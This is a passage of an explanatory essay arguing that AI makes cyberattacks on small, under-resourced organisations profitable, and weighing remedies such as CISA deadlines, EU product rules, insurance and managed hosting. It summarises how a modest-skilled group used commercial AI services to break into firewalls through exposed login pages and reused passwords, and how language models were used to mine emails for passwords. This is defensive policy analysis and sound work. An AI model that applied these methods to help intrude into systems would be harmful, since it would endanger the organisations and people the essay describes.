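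Murphy and Stone apply this reasoning to organisations. Until recently, most steps of an intrusion needed a skilled person. There were far fewer skilled attackers than vulnerable companies, partly because the software industry pays well for the same skills and the risk of arrest deterred some people.

An attack pays when the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost. The targets and values below are invented.

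| Target | Gain from success | Chance of success | Expected gain | Pays at a cost of $10,000 | Pays at $2,000 | Pays at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | $10 million | 0.5% | $50,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manufacturer | $400,000 | 5% | $20,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| School district | $50,000 | 10% | $5,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dental practice | $5,000 | 20% | $1,000 | No | No | Yes |

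Banks were always worth attacking, so cheaper attacks make little difference to them. As attacks get cheaper, school districts and then dental practices also become worth attacking, even though they haven't changed anything.

The same condition gives the standard a defender has to meet. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack stops paying once the defender blocks a share of attempts greater than

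1 − c/b,

where c is the cost of the attack and b the gain from success. At a cost of $10,000, the school district needs to block 80% of attempts, and it already blocks 90%. At $200 it needs to block 99.6%. The dental practice used to need no defence at all, because the attack cost more than the practice was worth to the attacker, and now it needs to block 96%.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to build than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. If an attacker earns $2 per user on average, the smaller program brings in $20,000. That doesn't cover an exploit that costs $50,000, but it would if language models cut the cost to $5,000. The models' mistakes matter little, because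 an attacker whose attempts fail one time in ten loses only a tenth of the income.

AI also makes it cheaper to find what a small victim has that is worth money. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had language models search half a million old emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A model found over 600, about twice as many as a standard scanning tool, with fewer false positives. The model's search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the standard tool, and would be worthwhile if each password were worth more than 40 cents. The study dates from May 2025 and used models far weaker than those of late 2026.

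### A campaign against easy targets

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes how a Russian-speaking individual or small group used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attackers looked for login pages that owners had left open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on accounts protected only by a password. They did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls. At several organisations they then took over the main sign-in system and targeted the backups, as ransomware gangs do.

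The attackers had left their plans and notes on an open server, so AWS could see how they worked. They had modest skills and relied on AI for planning, tools and commands. According to their notes, they repeatedly failed against patched systems and closed ports, and then usually moved to an easier target. These files are strong evidence of the attackers' methods, but AWS's view that the campaign would once have needed a larger and more skilled team is a judgement, because nobody can observe the same campaign without AI.

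Murphy and Stone's argument has weak points. Automated attacks reached small targets long before language models did, so AI extends an old trend. Criminals still have to turn access into money, and negotiating a ransom or laundering the proceeds may not get cheaper as fast as breaking in does. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, because it removes the habits and reused tools that investigators look for. That may be true of attackers who run open-weight models themselves, but those who use commercial services leave records with the provider.

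### Why they fall behind

Some owners can't patch their equipment because no patch exists. Murphy and Stone write that after Heartbleed, owners of industrial control systems and network equipment had to wait weeks while each maker rebuilt and tested its own software. Owners never received a fix if the maker had gone out of business.

Other owners have a patch but can't stop the system to install it. If a chemical plant shuts down for maintenance once a year, a patch that comes out on a random day will wait six months on average, which is about as long as the best closed models' lead over open ones. Hospitals have a similar problem with scanners and monitors, which they often can't alter without the maker's approval. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, recommends "compensating controls" for systems like these. For example, a hospital could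 put an old scanner behind a firewall that lets it connect only to the computer that stores its images.

The owners of abandoned devices have forgotten them or never thought of them as computers. In 2016 the Mirai malware spread through internet-connected devices by logging in with factory-default or publicly known passwords. Its operators used the infected devices as a *botnet*, a network of hijacked machines, to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) concludes that a beginner's methods can capture enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets. One victim was Dyn, a company whose service helped browsers find other companies' websites.

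Mirai is evidence against the idea that publicity weakens an attack. The botnet had infected 200,000 to 300,000 devices when its source code became public at the end of September 2016. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, infections peaked at 600,000 two months later and then fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Publication helped other criminals more than device owners, because the criminals used the code to make new variants, which competed with one another for the same devices. The later fall doesn't show that owners changed their passwords, because the figures cover only infected devices.

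The security-rating company Bitsight scanned more than a million organisations for flaws in the KEV catalog. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, reports that organisations with more employees fixed these flaws faster, even though their larger networks made them more likely to have one. This suggests that staff shortages slow repairs. Education and government organisations often had these flaws and were slow to fix them. A flaw from 2012, for which a patch had been available for years, was unusually common in schools and universities. Owners of machines still vulnerable to Heartbleed met CISA's deadline for fixing it only 0.44% of the time, probably because more attentive owners had fixed it long before.

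Organisations with large IT departments can also fall behind. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, learned of a serious flaw in March 2017 and patched it within days, except on one old web application that it had overlooked. Intruders got in through that application in May, and Equifax noticed only at the end of July. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended an inventory of the company's systems and automatic patching, either of which might have caught the mistake. The company had set deadlines for these changes and missed them.

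The Equifax case also shows that a company may bear only part of the harm from a breach. The stolen records concerned about 148 million Americans, and Equifax paid at least $380 million in compensation, or about $2.60 for each of them. It also lost three senior executives and rebuilt its security division. A company that expects others to bear some of the harm has less incentive to spend on preventing it. The owner of a hijacked camera has even less, because the camera may keep working normally while it helps attack someone else's website.

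### Deadlines that bind

In 2021, CISA created the KEV catalog and ordered federal civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date. Other organisations could read the list but were not required to act on it, so the two groups can be roughly compared.

| | Federal agencies | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Fall by 2023 in the share of KEV flaws open for 45 days or more | 72% | 31% |
| Critical KEV flaws with a one-week deadline that owners fixed on time | 53.6% | 34.2% |

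The first row comes from *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, who worked at CISA. It compares federal agencies with state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning service. If federal agencies had improved only as much as this group, 69% of the original share would have remained. In fact 28% remained, about 59% less. But the two groups may have started from different levels, and CISA was assessing its own programme.

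The second row is Edwards' and covers all the other organisations Bitsight could observe. Across all the deadlines, agencies fixed 63% more flaws on time than other organisations, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Bitsight could detect only about a fifth of the catalog from outside, and federal agencies differ from other organisations in more than their deadlines. Still, two separate measurements agree in direction. SecurityWeek notes that the directive carried no penalty for missing a deadline. A deadline, a short list and an overseer who could see the results seem to have been enough for a sizeable improvement, though agencies still missed almost half of the one-week deadlines.

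In June 2026 CISA replaced that directive with BOD 26-04, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. CISA (2026) ranks flaws by whether the system faces the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether attackers can automate the exploit and how much control it would give them. According to Tenable, a security company, agencies must fix the most dangerous combinations within three days and check whether an intruder has already got in. They can leave the least dangerous until the system's next major upgrade.

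Letting agencies delay some repairs may help as much as the shorter deadline. Paubox, an email-security company, reports that when CISA analysed one large agency, 1% of its flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for an upgrade. If organisations can complete only a fixed number of repairs, as Verizon's figures suggested, delaying the less urgent ones lets them concentrate on the flaws attackers are most likely to exploit. It is unclear whether agencies can meet a three-day deadline, because the evidence above comes from deadlines of a week or more.

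The directive's larger limitation is that it binds only federal agencies. CISA encourages other organisations to follow it, but those that most need a deadline, such as schools and town councils, don't have one.

### Product rules, insurance and liability

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on the makers of connected products instead of their owners. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are using, as well as severe security incidents. They report through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Companies' disclosure of flaws had until then been mainly voluntary (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*).

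Reporting informs the authorities sooner, but a manufacturer that has closed can't issue a patch. The parts of the Act that would help neglected devices most, such as secure default settings and security updates, normally for at least five years, take effect on 11 December 2027. They apply to products sold after that date, and to older products only if somebody substantially modifies them. If owners each year replace a tenth of the devices that were in use at the end of 2027, half of those devices will still be running at the end of 2032.

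Insurers can reach organisations that no regulator covers, by refusing to insure companies that lack certain protections or by charging them more. They enforce such conditions at least occasionally. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of a manufacturer hit by ransomware, arguing that the company had overstated its use of extra sign-in steps. But insurers usually learn about small customers from a questionnaire, and the smallest organisations often have no insurance. Insurers can also choose the wrong conditions, as they did when they required yearly phishing training. Good measurements of whether insurance makes companies patch faster are lacking.

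Murphy and Stone want companies to bear more of the harm directly, by letting people sue a company that loses their data if it failed to meet minimum security practices set by law. They accept that this would work best on large companies with lawyers, since a small business may never hear of the rule. They propose that governments pay for part or all of a security audit for small businesses.

### Services that patch for their customers

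Suppose 1,000 small organisations each run their own server, and each has a 30% chance of patching it within a week. After a week, about 700 will still be vulnerable. If they all move to one hosting provider that has a 95% chance of patching their servers within a week, the expected number falls to 50, but there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 will still be vulnerable.

Some of the firewalls in the AWS case were grouped in ways that suggested one service company managed them for many clients, so one careless provider may have exposed them all. Customers need a way to tell good providers from bad ones. Large buyers can also set terms that small ones can't. FedRAMP (2026), the American programme that approves cloud services for government use, is requiring providers to adopt rules matching BOD 26-04 by 7 December 2026. A school that uses one of those services may benefit from the rules even if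 no government can impose them on the school.

Hosting doesn't help with pump controllers or X-ray machines, which have to be on site. Hosting also requires a migration, which an organisation with one administrator may put off for the same reasons it puts off patches.

### The August 2026 call

In August 2026, more than 100 companies signed an open letter that was mainly about these organisations. TechInformed later put the number of signatories above 150. The signatories ask governments to pay for defence at essential services that lack staff or money, and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments AI tools and practical help. They ask security companies to help install the tools and check the repairs, and AI developers to provide funding and training as well as access to models.

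The signatories sell many of the things they recommend, and the letter contains no sums of money or deadlines. Its most useful proposal may be that security companies judge their progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work. Counting protected organisations gives a vendor a reason to help one more small utility, which counting discovered flaws does not.

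### Whether the remedies come too late

The best reason for optimism is that the 2026 firewall campaign would have been easy to stop. Owners could have closed the login pages to the internet or added a sign-in step, and neither requires new equipment or much expertise. The attackers quickly gave up on anyone who had taken basic precautions. Federal agencies have shown that ordinary, bureaucratic organisations improve when they have a short list of fixes and a deadline, even without penalties. Device makers and hosting companies can make thousands of customers more secure at once. AI can also do some of the work that small organisations never had the staff for, such as keeping an inventory of their systems.

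This optimism has a limit, because an attacker who moves on looks for an easier target. The basics protect an organisation partly because others neglect them. If most organisations adopted them, attackers would have to put more effort into each target, though AI also reduces the effort required. Defenders would still be much better off than they are today.

The remedies may come too late. Murphy and Stone observe that trailing-edge organisations tend to spend on security only after an attack, and that the spending takes years to have an effect. If attacks rise sharply, many victims will look for the same few specialists at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 organisations each need three months of a specialist's time and 500 specialists are available. The work would take five years, and half of the organisations would wait more than two and a half. AI tools that reduced each job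 to three weeks would cut the total to about 14 months, still longer than the best closed models' lead over open ones.

On this evidence, the pessimists are probably right about equipment that owners have to replace, and the optimists are probably right about accounts and login pages. A town council can add an extra sign-in step this month, but a water utility may run the same controllers into the 2030s. Until it replaces them, the utility depends on keeping them off the internet and being able to run the plant by hand.
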